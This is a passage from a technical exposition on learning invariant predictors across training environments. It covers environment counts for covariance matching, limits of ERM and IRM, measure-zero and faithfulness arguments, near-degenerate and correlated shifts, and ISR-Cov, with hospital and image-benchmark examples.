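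### Why each round needs new environments

After the first round, the learner has at most 250 spurious directions left. It can repeat the argument in this smaller space, where the ratio for going from 250 to 125 is again about 1, but it needs a new group of hospitals. The argument for a single projection assumes that the projection is fixed before the noise is drawn, but the surviving directions depend on the first group's noise, because the learner kept exactly those in which that noise happened to agree. If it reused the same hospitals, their covariances would already match on everything that was left, and the second round would remove nothing.

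New hospitals avoid this because their noise is independent of the first group's, so the surviving directions can be treated as fixed. Gaussian noise also has the same distribution in every direction. If P is the projection chosen so far, the entries of PG_e are therefore again independent standard normal numbers, and the second round repeats the first in fewer dimensions. Each round at least halves the number of spurious dimensions until one or two are left, and Chen and colleagues show separately that three more environments remove those with probability one.

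Independence also matters within a round. The exponent in the probability bound grows in proportion to E because every pair of environments has its own noise. Any noise that two hospitals shared would cancel when the learner subtracts one covariance matrix from the other.

### Log d_s or its square

The abstract gives the number of environments as O(log d_s), meaning at most a constant times log d_s, but the requirements stated in the proof add up to more. The main lemma requires a number of environments proportional to log(D/d_s) + log d_s in every round, and there are on the order of log d_s rounds. If D is a fixed power of d_s, the total is on the order of (log d_s)².

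Adding up the more precise requirement for each round doesn't change this. Each time the number of surviving dimensions k halves, log(d_s/(k − 1)) grows by about the same amount, so the rounds need environments roughly in proportion to 1, 2, 3 and so on. After T rounds the sum is about T²/2. Theorem 4.1 allows for this because it requires Ω̃(1) environments per round, a notation that hides logarithmic factors in D, d_c and d_s. The introduction to the revised version instead gives O(1) per round, which leaves out those factors. For 500 spurious dimensions, log d_s is 6.2 and its square is 39, each multiplied by an unknown constant.

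The extra logarithm comes from the method of proof, though. In *Fano schemes of generic intersections and machine learning*, Király and Larsen (2013) count dimensions for covariance matrices that are known exactly and have no special structure. The work grew out of a method for separating steady brain signals from drifting ones. Applied to the spurious features, their count says that with three or more environments, no k-dimensional projection matches once

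E − 1 > 2(d_s − k)/(k + 1).

This has the same form as the requirement of Chen and colleagues, but without the logarithm. It follows from the usual count of equations and unknowns, since a projection has k(d_s − k) free parameters and each environment after the first imposes k(k + 1)/2 equations.

With exact covariances, an even simpler argument shows that two new environments per round are enough. Let Δ be the difference between their spurious covariance matrices. If the two environments agree on k spurious directions, multiplying any of these directions by Δ gives a vector perpendicular to all k of them. In the earlier example, Δ = diag(1,−1) turns (1,1) into (1,−1). The noise makes Δ invertible with probability one, so the k directions give k linearly independent vectors perpendicular to the originals. All 2k vectors are then linearly independent, so k can be at most d_s/2.

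Starting from 500 spurious dimensions, successive rounds of two environments leave at most 250, 125, 62, 31, 15, 7, 3, 1 and finally none, for a total of nine rounds and 18 environments. The claim of O(log d_s) is therefore correct for the model as stated, with a small constant and no dependence on D. A hospital group with ten sites could complete five rounds and would have at most 15 spurious dimensions left, versus 491 if it compared only means.

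Unlike the short proof, the longer one shows that every spurious projection misses by a definite margin, with squared mismatches that sum to at least a constant times E·k(k − 1)·d_s. A learner with finite data needs such a margin because it must estimate the covariances and can't distinguish a tiny mismatch from sampling error. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't use the margin.

Working in rounds greatly reduces the number of environments the learner needs. If it instead looked for the largest projection that matched across all 18 environments at once, as many as 51 spurious dimensions could survive, by Király and Larsen's count. To be sure that none survived, it would need 501 environments, the same d_s + 1 that general position requires for means. (Matching means as well as covariances would roughly halve this, by the criterion of Király and colleagues, because each environment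 would then supply two equations for every direction.) Rounds help because the learner discards most of the space before it uses the later environments, and what is left is very unlikely to contain a spurious direction on which they all happen to match. A learner that uses all the environments at once can search the whole space for such a direction. Chen and colleagues describe working in rounds as preventing the environments from "colluding".

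### What the noise does not do for ERM and IRM

The smoothed model gives every method the same noisy environments. Chen and colleagues prove lower bounds on how many of these environments ordinary training and IRM still need.

Theorem 4.2 concerns ordinary training. Suppose that the invariant features have covariance σ_1²I, and that the non-random part of every spurious covariance is σ_2²I. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal number is below t. Then any linear classifier whose accuracy is at least

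Φ(2‖μ_c‖/min(σ_1, σ_2))

in every training environment is wrong at least half the time in every test environment with reversed spurious means. With one invariant feature of mean 1 and all these variances equal to 1, the threshold is Φ(2), or 97.7%. The invariant feature alone reaches only 84.1%. A classifier above the threshold must get more of its signal from the spurious features than from the invariant one, so when the spurious part changes sign, it outweighs the rest.

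This result applies only if ordinary training reaches the threshold, which the theorem doesn't establish. The noise makes the threshold harder to reach, since a spurious direction with variance 500 needs a mean of about 22 to separate the classes as well as the invariant feature does. The theorem also lists E ≤ d_s among its conditions, but the proof doesn't use it, so the argument is the same with more than d_s environments. The first version of the paper said that ERM and IRM "cannot generalize" with far fewer than d_s environments. The revised version says, more accurately for ERM, that they "can fail" to find the optimal invariant predictor.

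The bound for IRM is stronger. Theorem 4.3 states that if E ≤ d_s and the spurious means are linearly independent, there is a nonzero weighted combination u of the spurious features with

uᵀΣ_eu = uᵀμ_e for every training environment e.

Suppose two hospitals have spurious means (1,0) and (0,1) and covariances diag(2,1) and diag(1,1). Adding 0.430 times the first spurious feature to 0.245 times the second gives a combined feature whose mean and variance are both 0.430 at the first hospital and both 0.245 at the second. Because its variance equals its mean at each hospital, the best weight on it is the same at both, so it satisfies IRM's constraint. Feature matching excludes it because its mean and variance differ between the hospitals.

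The proof is geometric. For each environment, the combinations u that satisfy the equation form an ellipsoid (an ellipse, if there are two spurious features) that passes through the origin. All the ellipsoids therefore meet at the useless solution u = 0. When the means are linearly independent, the ellipsoids cross there instead of just touching, and closed surfaces that cross cleanly meet an even number of times. Two ellipses that cross at one point, for example, must cross again elsewhere. The second meeting point is the spurious feature. Noise in the covariances changes the shapes of the ellipsoids and moves this point but can't remove it.

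The theorem shows only that IRM's constraint allows the spurious feature. But adding this feature to the invariant ones also lowers the training loss without violating the constraint, as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' construction for the original model. An exact solution to IRM's problem therefore relies on spurious features whenever E is at most d_s, however random the covariances are. Chen and colleagues say that IRM may favor the spurious feature if its signal is stronger than that of the invariant features, but this condition is unnecessary because a predictor can use both.

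### Solving the model with two environments

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues point out that their model has a much faster solution. Take the positive examples from two environments and subtract one covariance matrix from the other. The invariant features contribute equally to both and cancel, leaving

B(Σ_1 − Σ_2)Bᵀ,

where B is the matrix that mixes the spurious features into the data. With probability one the difference in the middle is invertible, so the result spans every direction in which the spurious features can move the data. The learner removes all these directions and computes the best classifier from the mean and covariance of what remains. Two environments are enough for any d_s.

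The method uses the same fact about Δ that let each round of matching halve the number of dimensions, but it looks for directions where the environments differ instead of where they agree. Wang and colleagues' ISR-Cov uses the same subtraction but must assume that the variances differ, whereas the noise in the smoothed model guarantees it.

Chen and colleagues call their two-environment method "extremely brittle" because it depends on specific aspects of the model, such as Gaussian features, and can't be extended to other settings. The subtraction needs only covariances, so Gaussian features matter mainly for the final classifier. The cancellation is more fragile, because if the spread of the invariant features differs even slightly between the two hospitals, or if the learner estimates the covariances from limited data, the difference generally spans every direction in the data, and removing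 them all leaves nothing. A practitioner could ignore small differences, but would have to choose a cut-off, and a weak spurious direction might fall below it. Iterative matching requires a similar choice about which mismatches are close enough to zero.

The more important difference is that a mismatch penalty can be added to the training of any neural network, while the subtraction works only when the data are a linear mixture of the features. Chen and colleagues say they wanted to explain why existing matching methods might outperform ERM and IRM, not to find the best algorithm for one model. For that purpose, it doesn't matter much that a special-purpose method needs fewer environments. But it does mean that the logarithm describes iterative matching, not the smoothed model, in which two environments already contain all the necessary information.

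### Tests on simulated data and noisy digits

The first experiment follows the model closely. It uses three invariant features, each with mean 1 and variance 1, and 32 spurious ones. The spurious means are drawn from a normal distribution with variance 10 in each coordinate, and the spurious covariances are G_eG_eᵀ with no arbitrary part. Chen and colleagues varied the number of environments from 3 to 15, with 1,000 examples in each, and tested on the same environments with the spurious means reversed. A classifier using only the invariant features can reach 95.8% accuracy, but the spurious features separate the classes better within any one environment, so training is likely to favor them.

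All these environment counts are well below d_s = 32, in the range where the theory predicts problems for IRM. Iterative matching and CORAL did much better than ERM and IRM with the same number of environments, and iterative matching did best. Chen and colleagues ran it with either one round or three. By Király and Larsen's count, three rounds of five environments would remove all 32 spurious dimensions if the covariances were exact, leaving at most 10 after the first round, at most 2 after the second, and none after the third.

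In the experiment, using separate environments in each round worked almost as well as using all of them in every round. The proof doesn't cover reusing environments, and reuse would be pointless if matching were exact. But the learner in the experiment only penalizes mismatches, so later rounds can reduce the mismatch left by earlier ones.

For the second experiment, Chen and colleagues divided 60,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits into 12 groups and added a row of 28 noisy pixels to each image. Each digit has its own average noise pattern, which is the same in all the training environments, while the noise covariance is again G_eG_eᵀ and changes between environments. A method that compared only means therefore could not distinguish the environments. At test, each image receives the noise pattern of a randomly chosen digit, so the correlation between noise and digit disappears but does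 not reverse.

The networks had between one and six layers. The matching stage of the original algorithm matches features regardless of whether they help predict the label, and Chen and colleagues note that on these images it would fail to extract useful ones. They instead tested variants of CORAL that train the classifier and match the features at the same time. The table gives the average test accuracy in percent for three of the networks, with the number of units in each layer.

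| Method | One layer (24) | Three narrowing layers (128, 50, 24) | Three equal layers (24, 24, 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 58.6 | 56.0 | 62.1 |
| IRM | 59.0 | 56.1 | 62.3 |
| CORAL, matching the last layer | 69.1 | 65.2 | 67.2 |
| CORAL, matching every layer, separate environments | 69.1 | 75.5 | 70.6 |
| CORAL, matching every layer, all environments | 69.1 | 77.9 | 70.4 |

Matching at every layer raised accuracy by 10 to 13 points in the narrowing network, but by only about 3 in the network with equal layers. Chen and colleagues conclude that shrinking the number of features from layer to layer is crucial, as it is in their algorithm. But the narrowing network is also much larger, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of narrowing from that of size. Even the best result is far below the 95% accuracy that small networks easily exceed on clean digits, so the network was probably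 still using the noisy row.

In both experiments, Chen and colleagues chose the learning rate and the strength of each penalty based on accuracy in the test environments. All the methods had this advantage, but someone deploying a model at an unseen hospital would not. More importantly, both datasets satisfy the theorem's assumption by construction, because the spurious covariances are drawn independently for each environment from the theorem's random distribution and vary in every spurious direction. The results are good evidence that matching works with limited data and imperfect optimization when environments differ in this way, but they aren't evidence about whether scanners in real hospitals do.

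## Environments that are almost degenerate

Several of these guarantees hold for all sets of environments except degenerate ones, which together have measure zero. Authors usually treat this exception as harmless, arguing that real environments will almost surely avoid it. Researchers in causal inference use the same argument to justify a standard assumption, and statisticians and philosophers in that field have disputed it for more than twenty years.

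### The measure-zero argument

Written out in full, the argument has four steps.

1. A set of environments is degenerate only if its parameters satisfy certain polynomial equations.
2. Some sets of environments violate these equations, so the sets that satisfy them have measure zero.
3. Real environments get their parameters from a smooth probability distribution over all possible values.
4. Real environments are therefore degenerate with probability zero, and the guarantee applies to them.

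Steps 1 and 2 are ordinary mathematics. For example, three hospitals with spurious means (a₁,b₁), (a₂,b₂) and (a₃,b₃) lie on one line only if

(a₂ − a₁)(b₃ − b₁) = (a₃ − a₁)(b₂ − b₁).

This is one equation in six numbers, so its solutions form a five-dimensional surface, which has no volume in six-dimensional space. Theorem 10 of Arjovsky and colleagues is a more elaborate version of the same reasoning.

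Step 3 is a claim about hospitals that the theorems assume without evidence. Measure zero implies zero probability only if the distribution is smooth. *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences* (Weinberger, 2017) uses the analogy of an infinitely thin dart, which has no chance of hitting a given line on a board exactly if nothing steers it there. Weinberger cites a sufficient condition from the philosopher Daniel Steel, that each parameter varies continuously even after we fix any of the others. For hospitals, the spurious mean at a tenth site must still be free to vary in every direction once we know the means at the other nine. Sites that buy from the same three scanner vendors don't meet this condition.

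A different problem with step 4 is that, even if exact degeneracy has probability zero, the environments may be so close to degenerate that no realistic amount of data would distinguish them from degenerate ones.

### Systems that cancel by design

Researchers who infer causes from observational data often draw a graph with an arrow for each direct effect. They assume *faithfulness*, which means that variables are statistically independent only when the structure of the graph implies it. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (Boeken, Forré and Mooij, 2024) gives an example of a violation. Opening a window makes a thermostat turn up the heating, and the extra heat exactly offsets the cold air. The data show no relation between the window and the room's temperature, even though the window affects the temperature both directly and through the heating.

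In a linear model, X₁ may affect X₃ both directly, with strength a₁₃, and through X₂, in two steps with strengths a₁₂ and a₂₃. If X₁ has variance 1, its covariance with X₃ is a₁₃ + a₁₂a₂₃, which is zero only if the direct and indirect effects cancel exactly. Such a cancellation violates faithfulness and hides a real effect in much the same way as degenerate environments hide a spurious direction. Spirtes and colleagues proved in 1993 that violations of faithfulness have measure zero in linear Gaussian models, and Meek proved the same for discrete variables in 1995.

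Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, objects that a set with measure zero isn't necessarily rare in practice. Rational numbers have measure zero among the real numbers, but people come across them all the time because they don't draw numbers at random from the number line. Similarly, biologists study organisms that survived, often because their internal mechanisms balance, rather than randomly chosen systems.

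Her main example is sea slugs in estuaries, where salinity changes greatly with the tides and seasons. Two ion pumps in their muscle cells together keep the cells' salt content steady, and the animals can also seal themselves off from the water. External salinity affects the cells through several routes, yet over a wide range the cells' salt content is independent of it. Even if the strengths of these mechanisms were once random, slugs whose mechanisms didn't balance would have died. Selection thus favours the parameter values that the measure-zero argument rules out.

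Violations can also arise without evolution. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) gives the example of exclusive-or relations, in which a variable is 1 when exactly one of its two causes is 1. If the causes behave like independent fair coins, the variable is independent of each cause alone, even though the two causes together determine it.

Shared hospital policies could cause the same problem. Suppose every site in a group uses a portable X-ray machine for patients too ill to stand. The look of a portable image would then correlate about equally with pneumonia at every site, so adding more sites from the group would not show that the correlation is spurious. A hospital outside the group might use its portable machines quite differently.

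### How common near-violations are

Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, accept a smooth distribution and ask how much of the parameter space lies close to a violation of faithfulness. They call a Gaussian model λ-strong-faithful if every correlation that the graph doesn't force to be zero is larger than λ in absolute value. This includes partial correlations, which measure the relation between two variables after accounting for others. The threshold matters because sampling error in a correlation is roughly 1/√n, so with n = 10,000 observations one can barely distinguish a correlation of 0.01 from zero.

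Each possible violation is a surface in the space of effect strengths, and counting correlations up to λ as violations thickens the surface into a slab. There may be many slabs, and they may curve through much of the space. Uhler and colleagues draw each strength uniformly from −1 to 1 and prove lower bounds on the share of models that fail. For ten variables and λ = 0.01, at least 9% fail when the graph is a tree, at least 37% when it is a single ring, and more than 99.99% when one cause acts on an outcome through eight intermediate variables.

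In simulated random graphs with ten variables and an average of two neighbours per variable, nearly all models failed at λ = 0.1, about 90% at λ = 0.01, and about 70% at λ = 0.001. Excluding weak effects helped a lot for trees but made hardly any difference for graphs with many intermediate variables, because strong effects can also cancel.

The percentages depend on the uniform distribution. As Uhler and colleagues note, a distribution concentrated near zero would produce more near-violations, and one concentrated near −1 and 1 fewer. We therefore can't infer from the results how often real systems come close to violating faithfulness. But the results do show that a smooth distribution, which is all the measure-zero argument requires, doesn't ensure that systems are far from a violation.

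### The defenders' reply

One of several defences of faithfulness comes from Boeken and colleagues, who extend the older results to all Bayesian networks on a given graph. (A Bayesian network is a causal graph together with the probabilities for each variable given its direct causes.) They prove that the faithful networks form an open and dense set, which means that a faithful network stays faithful under any small enough change, and every unfaithful network has faithful ones arbitrarily close to it. The result doesn't assume a probability distribution over networks, so it doesn't give the probability that a network is faithful. They also show that, under regularity conditions, standard algorithms for finding the graph converge to the right answer on an open and dense set of networks as the data grow, though the amount of data needed can vary enormously between networks.

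In *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference* (2008), Zhang and Spirtes instead weaken the assumption. Failures of faithfulness can sometimes be detected because no graph fits the observed pattern of independence. They prove that the only failures that can escape this check involve three variables that are all directly connected, as in the thermostat example.

Weinberger defends faithfulness without claiming that violations are rare. He argues that when something coordinates effects so that they cancel, as when a city hires just enough traffic police to offset the danger of faster roads, the model has left out a relevant variable. Adding the city's policy to the model restores faithfulness, provided that some policies would not produce the cancellation. When effects cancel by coincidence, he argues that models that don't need the coincidence explain and predict better. However,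 in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference* (2023), he concludes that the traditional defences fail for systems that regulate themselves, and that such cases should be widespread. He still considers causal inference possible for these systems, using separate models for different time scales.

These replies apply only partly to environments. With unlimited data, a learner that knows the number of invariant features can check for degeneracy by counting the directions in which the environments' averages differ. For hospitals with spurious means (1,1), (2,1) and (3,1), it would find one direction where there should be two. But a learner that doesn't know this number can't distinguish the constant spurious feature from a second invariant one. Weinberger's reply helps in choosing which hospital to add. If a shared rule about portable machines hides a spurious feature, the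 group needs data from a hospital with a different rule.

### Measuring the distance from degeneracy

Zhou and colleagues work out how much harm near-degeneracy does in a regression model with d features. Of these, k are invariant. They are independent standard normal variables, and the label Y is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The other d_s = d − k features are spurious. In environment e, the spurious features equal μ_eY plus independent standard normal noise, where the vector μ_e lists how strongly each one follows the label at that hospital.

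In this model the separation γ is the largest difference between any two hospitals in any single entry of μ_e. It is easy to interpret, but it can be large even when the environments are useless for telling some spurious features from invariant ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore also define the environment-difference matrix

F = Σ_{e<e′} (μ_e − μ_e′)(μ_e − μ_e′)ᵀ,

which sums over all pairs of environments. For a direction v of length 1, vᵀFv is the sum of the squared differences between environments along v. The smallest eigenvalue, λ_min(F), is the value of this sum in the direction where the environments differ least. If it is zero, some spurious direction is completely unexposed.

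The table compares three sets of hospitals.

| Values of μ_e | γ | λ_min(F) |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1), (2,1), (3,1) | 2 | 0 |
| (1,1), (2,1), (3,1.1) | 2 | 0.005 |

Measured by γ, the hospitals on a line are twice as diverse as those in the first row, but they never expose the second spurious feature. In the last row, a small change to one hospital puts the set in general position, so the theorems for unlimited data apply. But λ_min(F) is still 200 times smaller than in the first row. Zhou and colleagues say that the amount of data needed scales as 1/λ_min(F), so the last set would need about 200 times as much data as the first.

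Full rank requires d − k + 1 = d_s + 1 environments, the same number as methods that compare means. Zhou and colleagues prove that with full rank, the invariant features are the only k-dimensional set that gives Y the same conditional distribution in every environment. Their proof excludes certain coincidences between environments as another set of measure zero, but this model doesn't need that exclusion. If two environments differed along a candidate set of features and still gave Y the same conditional distribution, those features would have to predict Y perfectly, which the noise rules out.

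Random environments can also be nearly degenerate. Suppose there are 500 spurious dimensions and 501 hospitals, and every entry of every μ_e is an independent standard normal draw. F has full rank with probability one. Its average eigenvalue is about 250,000, but its smallest is typically about 0.3, by a standard result on random matrices. The hospitals therefore expose an average direction more than 800,000 times as much as the weakest one. With 1,001 hospitals, the ratio drops to about 12. In practice, a group relying on differences in means would need well over d_s + 1 randomly varying hospitals.

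### The critical sample size

Zhou and colleagues assume that λ_min(F) is at least a constant times γ², which excludes the last two rows of the table for any reasonable constant. Under this and some regularity conditions, they derive a critical number of samples per environment,

n* = C₀ k(d − k)/(Eγ²),

where C₀ depends on the noise and on how well-conditioned the data are. If n is below n*/2, every method has a large error on some problem of this kind. Above 2n*, some method has a squared error of at most a constant times k(d − k)/(nEγ²). The factor k(d − k) is the number of free parameters in a k-dimensional subspace of d dimensions.

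Suppose there are 4 invariant features, 16 spurious features and 17 hospitals (the fewest that allow full rank), with C₀ set to 100 for illustration. If γ = 1, the critical size is 100 × 64/17, or about 376 images per hospital and 6,400 in total. Halving γ to 0.5 raises this to about 1,506 per hospital and 25,600 in total. At γ = 0.1, the total is 640,000. Doubling the number of hospitals while keeping γ = 1 halves the number of images per hospital and leaves the total at 6,400.

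Even with enough data, the invariant features may be hard to find. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with just two environments and one invariant direction, which an exhaustive search can find from a moderate number of samples. Any fast algorithm that solved these problems could also find a few relevant variables hidden among many, a task they assume to be hard. In their simulations, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search. The theorem depends on the unproved hardness assumption and concerns specially built problems, so it doesn't show that typical datasets are this difficult.

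### Experiments on separation

By default, the simulations had four environments and 20 features, four of them invariant. An algorithm had to pick out the invariant features, and its accuracy was the share of its picks that were right. Zhou and colleagues varied one property at a time.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| γ from 0.1 to 0.6 | 20% | 100% |
| Samples from 200 to 2,000 | 70% | 100% |
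| Invariant features from 8 to 3 | 73% | 100% |
| Signal-to-noise ratio from 1 to 10 | 75% | 93% |

Picking four of the 20 features at random would also give 20%, so at γ = 0.1 the algorithm learned essentially nothing. The changes aren't equal in size, though, because by the formula raising γ sixfold is equivalent to using 36 times as much data, while the data in the second row increases only tenfold.

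The simulations also don't test the full-rank condition, which would require 17 environments. The algorithm could succeed with four environments because each feature was either wholly invariant or wholly spurious. It had to choose among 4,845 sets of four columns, while the general problem requires searching a continuous space of mixtures.

On Colored MNIST, Zhou and colleagues set γ by changing how much the link between colour and label differed between training environments. As γ rose from 0 to 0.8, IRM's accuracy on the worst group of images rose from 61% to 84%, and ordinary training's rose from 54% to 76%. Diversity between environments also compensated for less data. With 1,000 images and γ = 0.4, IRM reached 76% on the worst group, against 61% with 2,000 images and γ = 0.

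Ordinary training ignores environment labels, so its gain of 22 points can't come from comparing environments. The gain probably arises because diverse environments also weaken the shortcut in the pooled data. *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* (Zheng and Teng, 2026) likewise reports that ordinary training comes closer to an invariant predictor as training environments differ more. In one of its comparisons on Colored MNIST, colour disagrees with the label in 10% of images in one environment and 50% in the other, instead of 10% and 20%. This lowers the overall agreement between colour and label from 85% to 70%, below the 75% agreement between shape and label in the standard dataset. A learner that used whichever feature agreed with the label more often would then switch from colour to shape.

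Zhou and colleagues also report results for "low" and "high" diversity on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, and on Waterbirds. Diversity is only a proxy for γ here, because they lowered the strength of the spurious correlation shared by the environments from 0.9 to 0. With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy rose from 76% to 89% on CelebA and from 68% to 84% on Waterbirds. Since the change removed most of the shortcut, we would expect this improvement even if the environments differed from one another no more than before.

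For practical use, they suggest measuring how much each learned feature's correlation with the label varies between environments, and taking the median over features. This median rose with worst-group accuracy on all three datasets. But it can be high even if a few features' correlations hardly vary, so, like γ, it can miss an unexposed direction.

### Shrinking the noise in the smoothed model

The cost of near-degeneracy is also easy to miss in the smoothed model of Chen and colleagues, where random noise in the covariances rules out exact coincidences. Suppose we multiply the noise matrix G_e by a small number σ, so that the spurious covariance becomes

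Σ_e = Σ̄_e + σ²G_eG_eᵀ.

Dividing every spurious feature by σ restores the noise to its original size but makes the adversary's part larger. The bound D on its squared variance becomes D/σ⁴. The number of environments in the theorem depends only on the logarithm of D, which increases by about 9.2 when σ = 0.1. The number required by the argument for exact covariances, two new environments per round, doesn't change.

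With finite data, the same change means that much more data is needed. The proof's guaranteed margin, the least total squared mismatch a purely spurious projection can have, is multiplied by σ⁴, so it shrinks 10,000-fold when σ = 0.1. The squared sampling error in an estimated covariance falls only as 1/n. If the adversary's part accounts for most of the variance, so that the sampling error stays about the same, detecting the smaller mismatch takes about 10,000 times as many images per hospital.

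## Correlated and low-rank shifts

Real environments can violate the assumptions behind these counts in two ways. Shifts are *correlated* if the environments resemble one another, as when ten hospitals follow the same imaging protocol. Shifts are *low-rank* if they all lie in a subspace with fewer than d_s dimensions, as when the hospitals differ only in how strongly their software sharpens the images. Neither property implies the other, because hospitals with a common protocol may still differ slightly in every direction, and hospitals that choose their sharpening independently still differ in only one.

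### A component that every hospital shares

A simple model of correlation writes each hospital's spurious mean as a shared part plus an independent part:

μ_e = m + u_e.

The vector m is the same at every hospital in the group and might come from their common protocol. The vector u_e is specific to hospital e and independent of all the others. The correlation ρ between two hospitals is the fraction of the variance that comes from m.

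When the learner subtracts one hospital's mean from another's, the shared part cancels:

μ_e − μ_1 = u_e − u_1.

The differences therefore carry no information about m, though the directions they span may capture part of it by chance. Suppose d_s = 100 and the group has ten hospitals. The nine differences span nine random directions, which on average contain 9% of the squared length of m. The other 91% lies in directions along which the ten hospitals don't differ, so a method that compares means treats it as invariant. With 51 hospitals, on average half of the squared length would still lie in such directions.

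The average of the independent parts over ten hospitals is also not exactly zero, and its component perpendicular to the differences is the same at every site. This chance agreement shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/E, whereas m disappears only as new hospitals reveal it.

The table gives typical results for ten hospitals when all variances are 1, the spurious means have an average squared length of 4, and one invariant feature has mean 1. The classifier uses everything that looks invariant.

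| Correlation between hospitals (ρ) | Mean of the surviving shortcut | Accuracy in training | Accuracy if the shortcut stops working | Accuracy if it reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 87.9% | 80.4% | 70.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 95.8% | 71.8% | 28.2% |
| 0.9 | 1.82 | 98.1% | 68.5% | 13.3% |

The invariant feature alone would give 84.1% accuracy throughout. Training on ten independent hospitals limits the loss of accuracy fairly well here, even though the theorems on means require 101. A classifier trained on ten correlated hospitals loses more accuracy, but looks better because its training accuracy is higher. Longer spurious means would make the results in every row worse.

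If ρ = 1, the hospitals have identical spurious means. Zhou and colleagues prove that, in this case, no amount of data can identify the invariant features in their regression model. They also conclude that a few diverse environments can be more informative than many similar ones, which is consistent with the table.

### Correlated hospitals can still be in general position

Because m cancels, this kind of correlation doesn't make a set of environments degenerate. If the independent parts come from a smooth distribution over all d_s dimensions, any d_s + 1 hospitals are in general position with probability one, however large m is. The same holds for a single hospital that recalibrates its scanner every year, if each year's spurious mean is the previous year's plus a small random change. Consecutive years are highly correlated, but each change still adds a new direction.

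Correlation increases the amount of data needed. At ρ = 0.9, with the total variance fixed, the squared differences between hospitals average a tenth of what they would be at ρ = 0, and every eigenvalue of the environment-difference matrix F shrinks by the same factor. Under Zhou and colleagues' scaling, the group then needs about ten times as much data.

The logarithmic guarantee for feature matching also seems to hold under some correlation. Between rounds, the proof by Chen and colleagues uses independence only to treat the surviving directions as fixed, which requires noise that is fresh given the past. An adversary already chooses the rest of the covariance matrix, Σ̄_e, so it could presumably depend on earlier groups too. For example, a new hospital could copy the average settings of earlier hospitals as long as it added some noise of its own.

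The shorter argument for exactly known covariances, in which two new environments per round halve the number of surviving directions, assumes even less. It works if each new hospital's covariance matrix has a smooth distribution over all possible matrices, given the matrices of all earlier hospitals. The difference between the two matrices in a pair is then invertible on the surviving directions with probability one, and 18 hospitals are still enough for 500 dimensions.

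This conclusion is inferred from how the proofs work and is not a published theorem. The longer proof also assumes that the noise within each group is independent when it bounds the probability of a near-match, so that step would need a new proof for correlated noise. Both proofs require noise in every direction.

### One corruption at many strengths

Consider an image filter that moves contrast from one spurious feature to another. Each hospital chooses its own setting s, and the covariance of the two features, given the label, is

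Σ_s = diag(1.5 + s, 1.5 − s).

Along a direction (a,b) of length 1, the variance is 1.5 + s(a² − b²). If a = b, the s term is zero, so the variance along (1,1)/√2 is 1.5 at every hospital.

The two hospitals that agreed by accident in the discussion of the smoothed model (variances 2 and 1 at one, 1 and 2 at the other) belong to this family, with settings s = 0.5 and s = −0.5. In that discussion, adding a third hospital with random noise in its covariance ended the agreement. Adding hospitals with the same filter at other settings does not end it, however many are added. If both features have mean 1 at every site, the accuracy of the classifier that uses this direction still falls from 93.7% to 41.4% when the spurious means reverse.

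Even if the hospitals pick their settings independently, at random and without repeats, the filter moves the three free numbers in a 2 × 2 covariance matrix along a single line. Matching in rounds doesn't help, because new hospitals agree on the surviving direction for the same reason the old ones did.

Subtracting covariance matrices works better here. The difference between two hospitals is (s₁ − s₂)diag(1,−1), which is invertible, so subtraction detects both spurious directions. The variance along (1,1)/√2 never changes, but the covariance between the projections onto (1,1)/√2 and (1,−1)/√2 equals s. Matching can discard (1,−1)/√2 and keep (1,1)/√2, whereas subtraction uses the covariance between them.

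The same reasoning applies to any corruption whose strength s changes the covariance by s times a fixed matrix. Suppose the matrix raises the variance in some independent directions, lowers it in others and leaves it unchanged in the rest. The table shows how many of 500 spurious directions remain after each method when the covariances are known exactly and the means don't change.

| Effect of the corruption | Survive matching | Survive subtraction |
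|---|---|---|
| Raises the variance in all 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Raises it in 490, lowers it in 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Raises it in 250, lowers it in 250 | 250 | 0 |
| Raises it in 3, leaves 497 alone | 497 | 497 |

Matching can pair each direction that gains variance with one that loses it, so the two changes cancel. In every row, two corruption strengths give the same result as a thousand.

The guarantees depend on how many dimensions the shifts span, and varying a single setting can produce shifts that span more than one if its effects are nonlinear. For example, if the spurious mean at setting s is (s, s²), then settings 1, 2 and 3 give (1,1), (2,4) and (3,9), which do not lie on a line. With d_s features that follow s, s², ..., s^(d_s), the means at any d_s + 1 different settings are in general position. But a short piece of such a curve is nearly straight, so means from a narrow range of settings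 would be close to degenerate, and a great deal of data would be needed.

### How ISR-Cov needs only two environments

The first row of the table is the case that ISR-Cov exploits. When Σ_e = σ_e²I, the subtraction of covariance matrices that solves the smoothed model with two environments works here too. For Wang and colleagues, it leaves

Δ = (σ₁² − σ₂²)BBᵀ,

where B again mixes the spurious features into the data. If σ₁ and σ₂ differ, Δ is zero along exactly d_c directions, and the learner keeps only those.

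Wang and colleagues prove that this gives the optimal invariant predictor for any d_s and any spurious means, even if the means are identical in every environment. Two environments are also the fewest any method could use, since a single environment has no other to be compared with.

This guarantee needs few training environments because the shifts have a convenient structure. It does not rely on randomness, and drawing σ_e independently for a hundred hospitals would reveal nothing that the first two had not.

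With finite data, ISR-Cov is less reliable when the two variances are close, because sampling error hides the boundary between zero and nonzero eigenvalues. Wang and colleagues therefore run it on many pairs of environments, up to 45 for ten hospitals, and combine the subspaces into one. This makes better use of the data but doesn't relax the assumption. A noisier detector might well increase the spread of all the scanner features by a similar factor, but it would probably blur the lung too, which violates the model.

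### The coverage principle

Low-rank shifts do no harm if future environments vary only in the ways the training environments did. The exposed subspace is the span of the differences between the training means. A learner that compares means discards this subspace and keeps the invariant features and any combination of spurious features that stayed constant across the training environments. If a new environment differs from the old ones only within the exposed subspace, those combinations are still constant there, and the classifier is as accurate as it was in training.

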